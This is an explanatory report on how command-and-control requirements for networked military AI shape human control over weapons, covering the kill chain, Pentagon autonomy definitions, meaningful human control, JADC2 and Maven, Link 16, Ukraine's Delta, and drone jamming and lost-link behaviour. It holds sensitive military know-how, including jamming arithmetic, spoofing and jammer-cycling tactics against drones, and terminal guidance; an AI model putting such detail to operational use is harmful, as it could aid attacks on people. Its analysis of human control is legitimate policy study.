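# Command-and-control requirements for networked military AI and what they do to human control

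## What do command and control, kill chain and meaningful human control mean?

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, follow the US military's dictionary in defining it as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces under them, to accomplish a mission. The term covers a general's right to give an order, the staff who draft it, the radio that carries it and the report that comes back.

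Armed forces now buy weapons that contain artificial intelligence (AI) as parts of a command-and-control system. Their written requirements, set before buying, say that the weapon must connect to a network, accept targets from distant sensors, help its side fire faster than the enemy, and work alongside other services and allies. These requirements partly determine how much the machine does alone and how much a person can still decide.

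People often use specialist terms loosely when they argue about networked military AI. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025; "the Pentagon" for short) has written its own definitions, and much of the debate uses them.

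Most of the terms can be explained with the example of a small armed drone circling over a road thirty kilometres from the people who fly it. A radio link sends the drone's video to an operator at a ground station and sends the operator's steering commands back. Staff at a headquarters sent the drone there, keep the list of things it may not strike, and talk to neighbouring units. Connectivity is the ability of the drone, the operator and the headquarters to exchange data when they need to. Lost-link behaviour is what engineers have programmed the drone to do when contact fails: fly home, circle, land, or carry on.

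Real crews are larger. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a single Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using its camera feed, involves three to six people. The pilot works with someone who monitors the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

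### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list began with an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

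The six steps belong to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. Deliberate targeting applies when there is time to add the target to a plan such as the air tasking order, the schedule of air missions. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against the common mistake of equating deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. A bridge, for example, can become a dynamic target if the need to hit it arises suddenly.

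With the drone over its road, the steps go like this.

1. Find. The camera picks up a shape under some trees. Software already does much of this work: CSIS describes automatic target recognition, which flags likely vehicles or people in the video, as routine in Ukraine.

2. Fix. The crew works out exactly where the object is and what it is: a rocket launcher, or a farmer's lorry. Software helps by combining sources. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management system, takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

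3. Track. The vehicle drives off and the drone has to keep it in view. Software can do this too. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril recognise and track targets on their own, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

4. Target. The name misleads, because this is the step of deciding. Is a strike lawful, do the orders allow it, which weapon should make it, and who approves? Software already assigns tasks and keeps friendly aircraft out of each other's way. A program that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve is a decision-support system. In the crews that CSIS describes, a commander still makes the call.

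5. Engage. The drone dives. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it crashes into its target), could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, though operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the targets on their screens and the drones could correct their course after the radio signal dropped.

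6. Assess. Someone judges whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it. The evidence for software is thinnest here. Just Security reports that in the war in Iran AI automates or advises on parts of the kill chain both before and after weapons fire, but gives no detail.

Software performs part of most steps in the kill chain, in one system or another, but it is harder to establish whether one machine has run the entire chain in combat. The best candidate is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS describes the V2U as the closest anyone has come and says nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but later in the same paper CSIS says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In an older case, a 2021 United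 Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Both cases rest on inferences about what a drone could do, which are weak evidence of what it did in a particular attack.

In a kill chain, the drone's video goes to its own operator, and a fixed set of people and weapons act on it. A kill web is a network in which many sensors can pass targets to many weapons, so the drone might find the launcher and a ship's missile might destroy it.

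### The decision loop

Another diagram, by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, describes the person rather than the target. It divides decision-making in combat into four repeating phases: observe, orient, decide and act. A drone operator observes the video, then orients by working out what it shows, given the orders, the map and yesterday's fighting. The operator then decides and acts, the scene on the road changes, and the loop begins again. US Marine Corps doctrine treats the loop as the basic sequence of command and control. It appeals to soldiers because the side that completes it faster acts on current information while the enemy is still reacting to old information. Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting. They want a human to keep control of the decision, but concede that the search for fast options may remove people from many steps.

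The phrases "in", "on" and "out of" the loop come from a slightly different concept, the engineer's control loop, and describe where the human is in relation to it. A person in the loop must act before the weapon fires at a target. A person on the loop watches the weapon work and can stop it. When the person is out of the loop, the weapon operates and nobody can intervene.

The difference between an operator "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is what the weapon does without a command. If the radio link fails before the operator has chosen a target, a drone built for an operator in the loop holds its fire, while one built for an operator on the loop goes ahead with the attack unless its designers have programmed it to stop. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, caution that the loop model is too simple. They note that live supervision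 fails when the enemy jams the link, the weapon has to respond too quickly, there are more machines than people can watch, or the information is too complex for a person to take in.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's definitions are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but no newer version had been published by early December.

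The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, since it needs no human input to attack, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

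| What the drone does | Pentagon's term | Place of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a launcher on the video; the drone flies itself into it | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| The drone picks and attacks launchers; the operator watches and can abort | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
| The drone hunts for launchers in a set area with no link to anyone | Autonomous | Out of the loop |

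A weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

A homing weapon therefore counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target, even if nobody can call the weapon back. The directive extends this to missiles whose seekers lock on only after launch. The crew controls such a missile by choosing the targets, then timing and aiming the launch so that, as far as possible, only those targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it searches when it switches on. If a bus drives into that area after launch, the person who chose the targets may never know.

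A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type, such as every tank of a certain model. This rules out the broadest instructions but leaves some cases unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists, and the definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt down the tanks one by one.

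The word "intend" makes the category depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. An Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Operators therefore use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

CSIS analysts object to the whole scheme on other grounds. They argue that people still apply the definitions to the individual drone, even though the choice of target is moving into software that directs many drones at once. They would classify that software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a person. Their proposal has some merit, because the directive covers only weapons, and a headquarters program that ranks targets may look like office software.

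### Two standards for the human part

The term "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with weapons law, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a proposed duty under international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token involvement. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

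People began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" widely without agreeing on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

Researchers have since tried to say what control consists of. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, set out six dimensions that a NATO team developed:

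- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or through limits set beforehand
- time to decide and intervene
- an accurate enough understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's state and of the reasons for its recommendations
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Time, understanding and influence are all matters of degree. When any of them runs short, the human's control is "nominal", and the person is there to satisfy a policy or to serve as a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame. That person cannot fairly be held accountable for the strike, and accountability is a large part of what campaigners want human control to secure.

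The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each engagement. The standard is deliberately vague because, as US diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016, the right level changes with the setting in which the weapon operates. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system but lays out requirements.

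The two standards often give the same result. The operator meets both if they have watched the launcher for ten minutes, know that the recognition software confuses launchers with lorries, and are free to call off the drone.

Suppose the headquarters software now picks out the vehicle, and the operator has four seconds and one button. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person formally selected the target, but that person has almost no control when measured against the six dimensions. The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status. It sets no minimum for time or information, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this arrangement complies.

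The split is sharper when headquarters sends the drone, without a link, to attack any rocket launcher it detects within a five-kilometre square during the next hour. Pentagon officials could approve this, because commanders would have exercised their judgment in choosing the square, the hour and the type of target, and in relying on the tests. It appears to fail Article 36's original wording, because nobody knows which vehicle the drone will hit, when, or who will be standing next to it. Yet the NATO team's list accepts limits set beforehand as a form of influence, and Boardman and McNeish consider prior control the only feasible kind in some conditions. That reading of meaningful human control is close to the Pentagon's position. Much then depends on whether the whole hour-long hunt counts as one attack or each dive counts as a separate one.

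### Fire superiority, interoperability and mission command

Fire superiority is an advantage in effective fire large enough that one side can move and act without prohibitive interference from the other. Effective fire hits or pins down what matters, so it depends on more than the number of drones in the air. If the enemy launcher can shoot and drive away in three minutes and the drone's crew needs five to get approval, the crew may lack fire superiority on that road even with plenty of drones.

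Interoperability is the ability of different services or countries to operate together, and it has three sides. The technical side is whether an allied artillery battery's computer can read the coordinates that the drone sends. The procedural side is whether both forces follow the same rules about what those coordinates mean. Allies differ on this. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine places positive identification of the target in the "fix" step of dynamic targeting, and the United States has reservations about numerous terms and definitions (NATO, 2016). A battery crew that receives a "fixed" target from an ally therefore needs to know whether anyone has confirmed what it is. The human side is training, language and trust, such as whether the battery commander believes the drone crew.

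Mission command means giving subordinates an aim and limits and letting them choose how to achieve it. It goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where Helmuth von Moltke the Elder gave general directives and encouraged independent action because he saw that commanders could not direct a vast battlefield in detail. For the drone unit, a mission command order might be to keep rocket launchers off the road until dusk and to strike nothing within 500 metres of the village. A live video feed makes it tempting to direct the unit in detail instead. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that a commander who can reach every unit will stop guiding subordinates and start dictating their moves.

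### What a requirement is

In military procurement, a requirement is a condition that a system must meet in testing before the armed forces buy it. An example, with invented figures, is "The drone shall hold its video link at thirty kilometres, under jamming of a stated strength, in nineteen flights out of twenty." A test can show whether the drone meets that condition, whereas "The drone should have a good radio" is too vague to test.

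A requirement starts with a need, which staff officers turn into numbers. They call the most important numbers key performance parameters, and a system that misses one risks cancellation. Under the Department of Defense directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, assesses these parameters for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers then build the system and check it against the numbers in developmental tests. Operational tests follow under realistic conditions, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which for the drone means jamming, decoys and camouflage. Officials decide whether to field the weapon, or put it into operational use, only after these tests.

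Human control is hard to turn into a testable requirement because no instrument measures appropriate judgment. Some of the directive's other demands are easier to test. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request the operator's input. The controls must show which actions the person performs and which the machine performs, and operators need a clear procedure for switching functions off. Someone must still set numerical limits for these requirements. The directive requires the risk of unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels", and its drafters say this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon would achieve by never firing.

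Boardman and McNeish include the writing of requirements among the points in a weapon's life where people can secure or lose control. One possible requirement for the drone is that it shall complete its attack on a selected target after losing the link. Another is that it shall break off and fly home. Testers could check either on a firing range. To meet the first, engineers must give the drone software that can track the right vehicle and distinguish it from others with no one watching. Under the second, the operator stays in charge to the end, but an enemy with a strong enough jammer can send the drone home every time.

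## How do military networks connect sensors to weapons?

Suppose a drone spots a rocket launcher, and the best weapon against it belongs to an artillery battery in another brigade. The drone has a radio link only to its own crew, so the launcher's position has to get from the crew's screen to the battery's computer. For decades, a person did this by reading out numbers over a radio. Armed forces have spent about thirty years trying to automate this step.

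The effort became known as network-centric warfare in the late 1990s. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued in a January 1998 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that fighting power would come less from individual ships, tanks or aircraft than from the links between them. Units that shared one picture of the battlefield could act faster and coordinate without waiting for orders.

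Watling (2023) recalls in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, that in practice it took years to give troops in Afghanistan live video from the drones supporting them, although the enemy there did not contest the airwaves. Hundreds of analysts had to go to the war zone to combine the data.

### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

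The current US version is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which began in 2019. The Pentagon added "Combined" to the front of the name in 2023 to include allies, so many documents call it CJADC2. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, it grew out of worries that most units could not get enough data to find and strike large numbers of targets quickly, and that each service kept building systems with little regard for the other services. In a typical operations centre, data arrive on several screens and an analyst retypes them into another system, a practice officials call "swivel chair" analysis.

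JADC2 is a concept for guiding investment, not a single system. The Army pursues it through Project Convergence, the Navy through Project Overmatch and the Air Force through the Advanced Battle Management System. The original slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful.

Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, reported that the Pentagon had announced a first working version of CJADC2 in February 2024. Fourteen months later, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding spending or measuring progress. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, could not explain how their own projects contributed. Excessive secrecy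 markings kept data from people who needed it, and nobody the auditors met knew of an office working on the problem. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved money and authority towards a single product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for planning and targeting. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo of 9 March 2026 that AI-enabled decision-making should be the "cornerstone" of JADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). He ordered a plan that would consider putting one manager in charge of the whole effort, and he gave Maven a permanent place in the budget.

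The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on joint command software in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reported that it asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven. The 2027 request lists $58.5 billion for AI and JADC2 combined, but Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* shows that $46 billion of this is for AI infrastructure. Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targets across a theatre of war, account for $2.3 billion of the $58.5 billion.

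The Army is also building its own battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control. The Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), and hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. It has no schedule showing which units get the equipment in which year, and no estimate of the lifetime cost. Army evaluators judged the radio and satellite links resilient at a test in early 2026, but they had not loaded the links to capacity, and they left testing over degraded connections for later events.

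A larger test followed in the Mojave Desert that summer. Within two months the Army was giving the network to another formation, as DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reported. In October the Army signed a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network, starting with I Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

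### The path of one target report

Watling uses an imagined case to follow a report through a British network. An infantry company discovers an enemy group preparing to attack its flank. A soldier places an icon on a digital map, or confirms one that a vehicle's sensor software has proposed. The radio then sends a grid reference, a label for the type of object and the time, which together take up perhaps fifty bytes. One second of video at a modest megabit per second uses as much capacity as about 2,500 such reports, so it makes sense to send the icon instead of the video.

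The receiving computer uses an agreed message format to identify which of the fifty bytes are the grid reference. Two networks with different formats need a gateway to translate between them. In Watling's example, a Wildcat helicopter joins the company's radio network, picks up the report and relays it in another format through other aircraft to a fire control headquarters. Every hop adds delay. A report of a parked vehicle may still be useful after a minute, but an aircraft's track needs continuous updates with almost no delay, so the network must send it ahead of everything else.

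At headquarters, software and analysts carry out data fusion, which means working out which detections are of the same object. If a satellite's radar image shows an air-defence radar in a field, and an airborne sensor then picks up something driving away from that spot, the two records probably describe one vehicle. Fusion needs more bandwidth than any other step because imagery, radar data and intercepted signals all have to reach the same place. It must also finish before the target moves again.

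Matching the target to a weapon adds little traffic. The software needs each battery's location, reach and remaining ammunition, and the positions of any friendly aircraft in the way. These data take up few bytes but have to be current. Authorisation takes even less capacity, since the answer is yes or no. Most of the delay in authorisation comes from the person, who has to read the report, check it against the orders and the list of protected sites, and decide.

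Watling would let headquarters approve some missions in advance. If a commander has assigned guns to support a particular battalion, the battalion's request could go straight to the guns with automatic clearance. He wants this to remain an exception because front-line units have fewer sensors to compare and so make more false identifications. They also can't see whether another unit needs scarce ammunition more.

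The firing data (coordinates, type of shell, time) are another small message, and the most urgent one when the target is moving. Orders for a complicated long-range strike can go over a slower satellite link. Assessment requires a second look at the target with a camera or radar. The image files are large, but they can usually wait until the network has spare capacity, unless the gunners need to know whether to fire again.

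### Link 16 and the net-ready requirement

The second network in the helicopter example is Link 16, the radio data link that most NATO combat aircraft, warships and air-defence units use. The system divides each second into 128 time slots, assigns slots to each participant so that terminals take turns transmitting, and hops between frequencies to make jamming harder. One Link 16 net carries roughly 30 to 115 kilobits per second, which is enough for thousands of short track reports a minute but too little for a single live video of the quality mentioned above.

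Participants commonly update a track every twelve seconds. In that time a lorry doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres, and a cruise missile covers about three kilometres. These updates are frequent enough to warn a battery that a missile is coming, but not to guide an interceptor to it.

Link 16 messages come from a fixed catalogue, which includes an order to attack a particular track. A pilot who receives that order can reply that the aircraft will comply or cannot comply. The designers assumed a person would receive the order, but the format does not require one, so software on an uncrewed aircraft could send the same reply.

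The Pentagon has required new systems to fit into its networks since the early 2000s, through the net-ready key performance parameter. The Joint Staff's 2012 version has three parts: a system must support the military tasks named in its requirement, be able to enter a network and let administrators manage it there, and exchange information effectively. To meet the last two, a drone might have to join the brigade network within two minutes and deliver 95 of every 100 target reports within five seconds (these figures are invented).

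A tester can check those numbers without knowing who uses the reports, so the drone passes whether an officer studies each one or a program forwards them all to a launcher. Anyone who wants a person to have thirty seconds to review each report has to add that as a separate requirement.

The net-ready rule has not produced a connected force either. GAO found that the Pentagon had largely prioritized each weapon's performance over its ability to work with others, and that contractors' proprietary designs still prevented systems from working together. Full command of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems.

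### The Integrated Battle Command System

Air defence has come closest to the original slogan. A battery armed with Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile, traditionally fires at what its own radar detects. The radar covers one sector of the sky, and if the enemy destroys the radar, the launchers beside it are of little use.

The Integrated Battle Command System connects radars and launchers separately to a common fire-control network, so any connected radar can serve any connected launcher. Software combines the radars' measurements into one track for each target and calculates which launchers can reach that target. A crew can then fire at a missile that its own battery's radar never detected. The system is in service with Polish forces, and US forces are now introducing it, according to Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*.

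The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, reported the system's 34th consecutive successful missile flight test in July 2026 in a press release, *Tested and Trusted* (WebWire). The test connected a new radar and a new launcher, which is the kind of link the system is built to make. But a flight test shows that a well-prepared system can handle targets its testers chose. The system also succeeded in flight tests in spring 2016, yet when soldiers operated it in a longer user trial, the Pentagon's test office judged the software immature and unstable. The Army did not hold the next such trial until 2020.

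This kind of integration can give a person more time. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes four minutes to cover 60 kilometres, so a connected radar 60 kilometres further forward gives the crew up to four extra minutes to identify it. The crew also depends on radars that other people run. If the software wrongly labels an airliner's track as hostile, every launcher on the network receives that label.

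### Delta

Ukraine's Delta gets a similar result with ordinary computers. Volunteers from the drone unit Aerorozvidka and developers at the defence ministry built it as a shared map that soldiers open in a web browser. Since early 2023 the government has allowed it to run on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't hit them. A reconnaissance crew marks a launcher on the map, another unit's drone confirms it, and a commander with a weapon in range takes the target. Gunners often calculate their firing data in a separate application, Kropyva. People have therefore done much of the target-to-weapon matching that American planners want software to do.

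Delta's effect is hard to measure because Ukraine has reasons to keep the details secret and to advertise the successes. Figures from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which supported Ukraine from Germany, give an idea of what shared data can do. The corps could tell from satellite data when Russian artillery was about to fire, and Watling reports that it warned Ukrainian units within minutes. The corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of an operation the audit does not name. These figures don't measure how many of the warnings or targets were correct.

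Letting any soldier open a shared map also makes the map easier to break into. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending users of Delta, the Ukrainian military's map, messages with a fake security certificate that installed software to steal their files.

### Should there be one network?

Watling argues that a single network for everything is a mistake. The volume of battlefield data is growing faster than the capacity to move it, so a force that tries to send everything to everyone will overload its links. Soldiers also have to carry the batteries for their radios, and if a headquarters routes its heavy traffic through an infantry section's radios, the section may run out of power in the middle of a fight. A commander who concentrates computers and analysts in one large headquarters to handle the data gives the enemy an excellent target for a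 missile.

He proposes three networks with a common data standard, so that selected information can cross between them.

| | Mobile ad hoc network | Kill web | Combat cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Neighbouring units share a picture | Headquarters controls fires | Commanders send plans and collect reports |
| Acceptable delay | Medium | Low | High |
| Bandwidth | Low | Medium | High |
| Need for an assured connection | Medium | High | Low |
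| Distance | Low | Medium | High |

In a mobile ad hoc network, every radio also relays other people's messages, so data can travel around a hill or a destroyed vehicle. This constantly drains batteries, and the network becomes less reliable as it grows. The kill web sends target data by whichever route is fastest at that moment, whether Link 16, a laser link or a satellite. The combat cloud stores files that staff and units open when they can, so the sender and the recipient need not be connected at the same time.

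Watling gives rankings but no figures, and the rankings are not entirely consistent. His summary rates the kill web's bandwidth as high and the combat cloud's as medium, but the table puts them in the opposite order. The rankings for delay do agree, and his argument rests mostly on those. A ten-minute delay makes a fire order worthless but does not affect a plan for the next day.

Watling also expects continual, uneven disruption to connections, of which jamming is one cause. Armies usually list a primary radio and three fallbacks, then move down the list as the enemy interferes, which he thinks is the wrong approach to reliability. He wants commanders to treat connection as an objective to fight for, deciding when and where they need it and committing signals troops and electronic warfare to getting it. The network should also show users when their information is out of date, since a soldier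 who trusts an old map may be worse off than one with no map.

Events since 2023 support Watling in part. The Army's new network runs a shared data layer over many kinds of radio and satellite link, much as he recommended. The Pentagon's 2027 budget documents instead aim to put command software "onto a single pane of glass". DefenseScoop reports that the same request includes $60 million for a virtual command centre for users with poor connections. Its planners therefore accept that the main cloud-based product won't always reach those users. Watling's design remains a sketch based on exercises and observed operations, and no army has tested all of it in combat.

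### China's networked warfare

Chinese planners have a comparable idea. China's 2019 defence white paper describes warfare as becoming "informationized", meaning built around information networks, with "intelligent" warfare to follow. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on China's military describes a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare. Chinese forces would use a network with big data and AI to find weak points in the US military's system, then strike them with combined forces from several services. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) calls this China's version of JADC2 or a countermeasure to it, and it appears to be both.

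The concept builds on an older Chinese doctrine that Jeffrey Engstrom examined for the RAND Corporation in 2018. Chinese military writers treat war as a contest between two systems, each with parts for command, strike, reconnaissance, information warfare and support. The aim is to paralyse the opposing system by cutting its flow of information and hitting its essential parts, which may not require destroying most of its weapons. Doctrine is weak evidence of what Chinese units can do today, but it suggests that China's first targets would include the links an American commander would use to approve a strike.

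### What integration does to control

Networks let commanders direct lower-level units themselves. Previously, a general worried about an unwatched valley told the staff, who passed an instruction to a subordinate, who could object that moving the scouts would endanger their existing task. With a shared map, the general can pick out a reconnaissance troop and redirect it personally. Watling warns that the troop's own commanding officer may then not know what it is doing or why. He considers this disastrous if it becomes a habit and asks senior officers for self-discipline, which is difficult to write into a procurement requirement.

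The same map can strengthen mission command, because a junior officer who knows where neighbouring units are needs fewer instructions and can depart from the plan without running into their fire. A headquarters with better intelligence and a legal adviser can also use its reach to stop a strike that looked justified to troops on the ground, provided that somebody at the headquarters is watching that strike rather than the others on the screen.

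Integration also moves choices into software. According to GAO, the JADC2 requirements of October 2024 include a function to generate courses of action and "select optimal courses". The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated a similar function in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a user turning a detection into a target, looking for the best weapon to strike it and moving on to the attack, all in one program. The user still made selections, but from options the program had prepared.

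That preparation matters more as the number of targets rises. At 55 targets a day, the XVIII Airborne Corps team had an average of 26 minutes for each. Its officials think advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. A larger staff could share the work, but nobody could rebuild each match from the original sensor data.

Officers make some of the choices even earlier. In Watling's kill web, they write files before the mission that set which reports the network sends first. Suppose the file puts rocket launchers at the top and has no entry for civilian traffic. A report of a launcher reaches headquarters in seconds, while a second report, of a bus stopped beside it, is held until the network has spare capacity. The officer who approves the strike may never learn of the second report.

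## What happens to human control when the link is jammed or lost?

A network is useful only while data can get through to the weapon, so each side tries to cut the other's links. Jamming means transmitting radio energy on the frequencies a receiver uses so that it can't pick out the signal it needs. In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone's control signal to a song playing from a speaker. His unit can drown it out with a bigger speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the two voices. The unit also practises spoofing, or sending the drone false commands while posing as its operator. For a time it sent Russian drones a command to reconnect, and they disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

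### Why a nearby jammer beats a distant operator

A radio signal spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance the same power covers four times the area, so an antenna collects a quarter as much of it. In open air, received power therefore falls with the square of distance. At the drone's receiver, the two signals compare like this:

jammer's strength ÷ operator's strength = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

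Suppose the jammer and the operator have equal power and equal antennas. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer's signal is (10 ÷ 1)², or 100, times stronger at the drone. An operator with a one-watt transmitter would need 100 watts to match the jammer, and the enemy can locate a transmitter that powerful more easily.

The ratio also changes during the flight. If the jammer is beside a target 10 kilometres from the operator, the two signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway there. At 1 kilometre from the target the jammer is 81 times as strong, and at 300 metres about 1,000 times. The link is at its worst over the last few hundred metres, where the camera starts to show whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher or a farmer's lorry.

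Real jammers often have a shorter reach than this arithmetic suggests. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to only 200 or 300 metres. Control radios can tolerate some interference, and many hop between frequencies. If a radio hops unpredictably among 100 channels, a jammer that has to cover them all can put only a hundredth of its power on each. That cancels the hundredfold advantage in the first example. At 300 metres, though, the jammer's signal would still be about ten times stronger than the operator's.

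A drone relies on one link to carry commands from the operator to a receiver on the drone, and another to carry video back to a receiver near the operator. A jammer beside the target mostly disrupts the commands, while one on the front line, closer to the operator, is a bigger threat to the video. Satellite navigation is even easier to jam, because its signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely weak when they arrive.

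Drones also lose contact without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block the signal, and Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukraine's own jammers frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones.

### What the drone does next

Engineers have to choose the lost-link behaviour before the flight. The main options differ in how much they leave to a person.

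| Lost-link behaviour | Who chooses the target? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base, or to the last place with a signal | A person; without contact there is no attack | The enemy can turn the drone back at will |
| Circle and wait | A person; without contact there is no attack | The drone runs out of fuel or battery |
| Land | A person; without contact there is no attack | The enemy may capture the drone |
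| Hold course and hope to regain the link | A person, once contact returns | Contact may never return |
| Continue to a target the operator has chosen | A person, who can no longer call off the attack | The scene may change, or the drone may lose its lock |
| Search for a new target | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | The drone may attack the wrong thing |

The enemy can exploit the cautious options. Secret's unit noticed that some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal and go forward again when it returns. By switching its jammer on and off, the unit can keep such a drone in one place until it runs out of fuel.

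A drone can cross a narrow jammed area by holding its course, which leaves the choice of target with the pilot. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a "cruise control" that keeps the drone's altitude, speed and direction fixed during the crossing. On the far side, the pilot takes over again and looks for a target.

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, lets a drone hit a target even when a jammer beside it cuts the link. The operator finds a vehicle on the video and locks on to it before the drone enters the jammed area. Software then tracks the vehicle in the camera's image and steers the drone into it. Because the operator still chooses the target, the weapon stays within what a 2012 Pentagon rule allows for semi-autonomous drones that lose contact.

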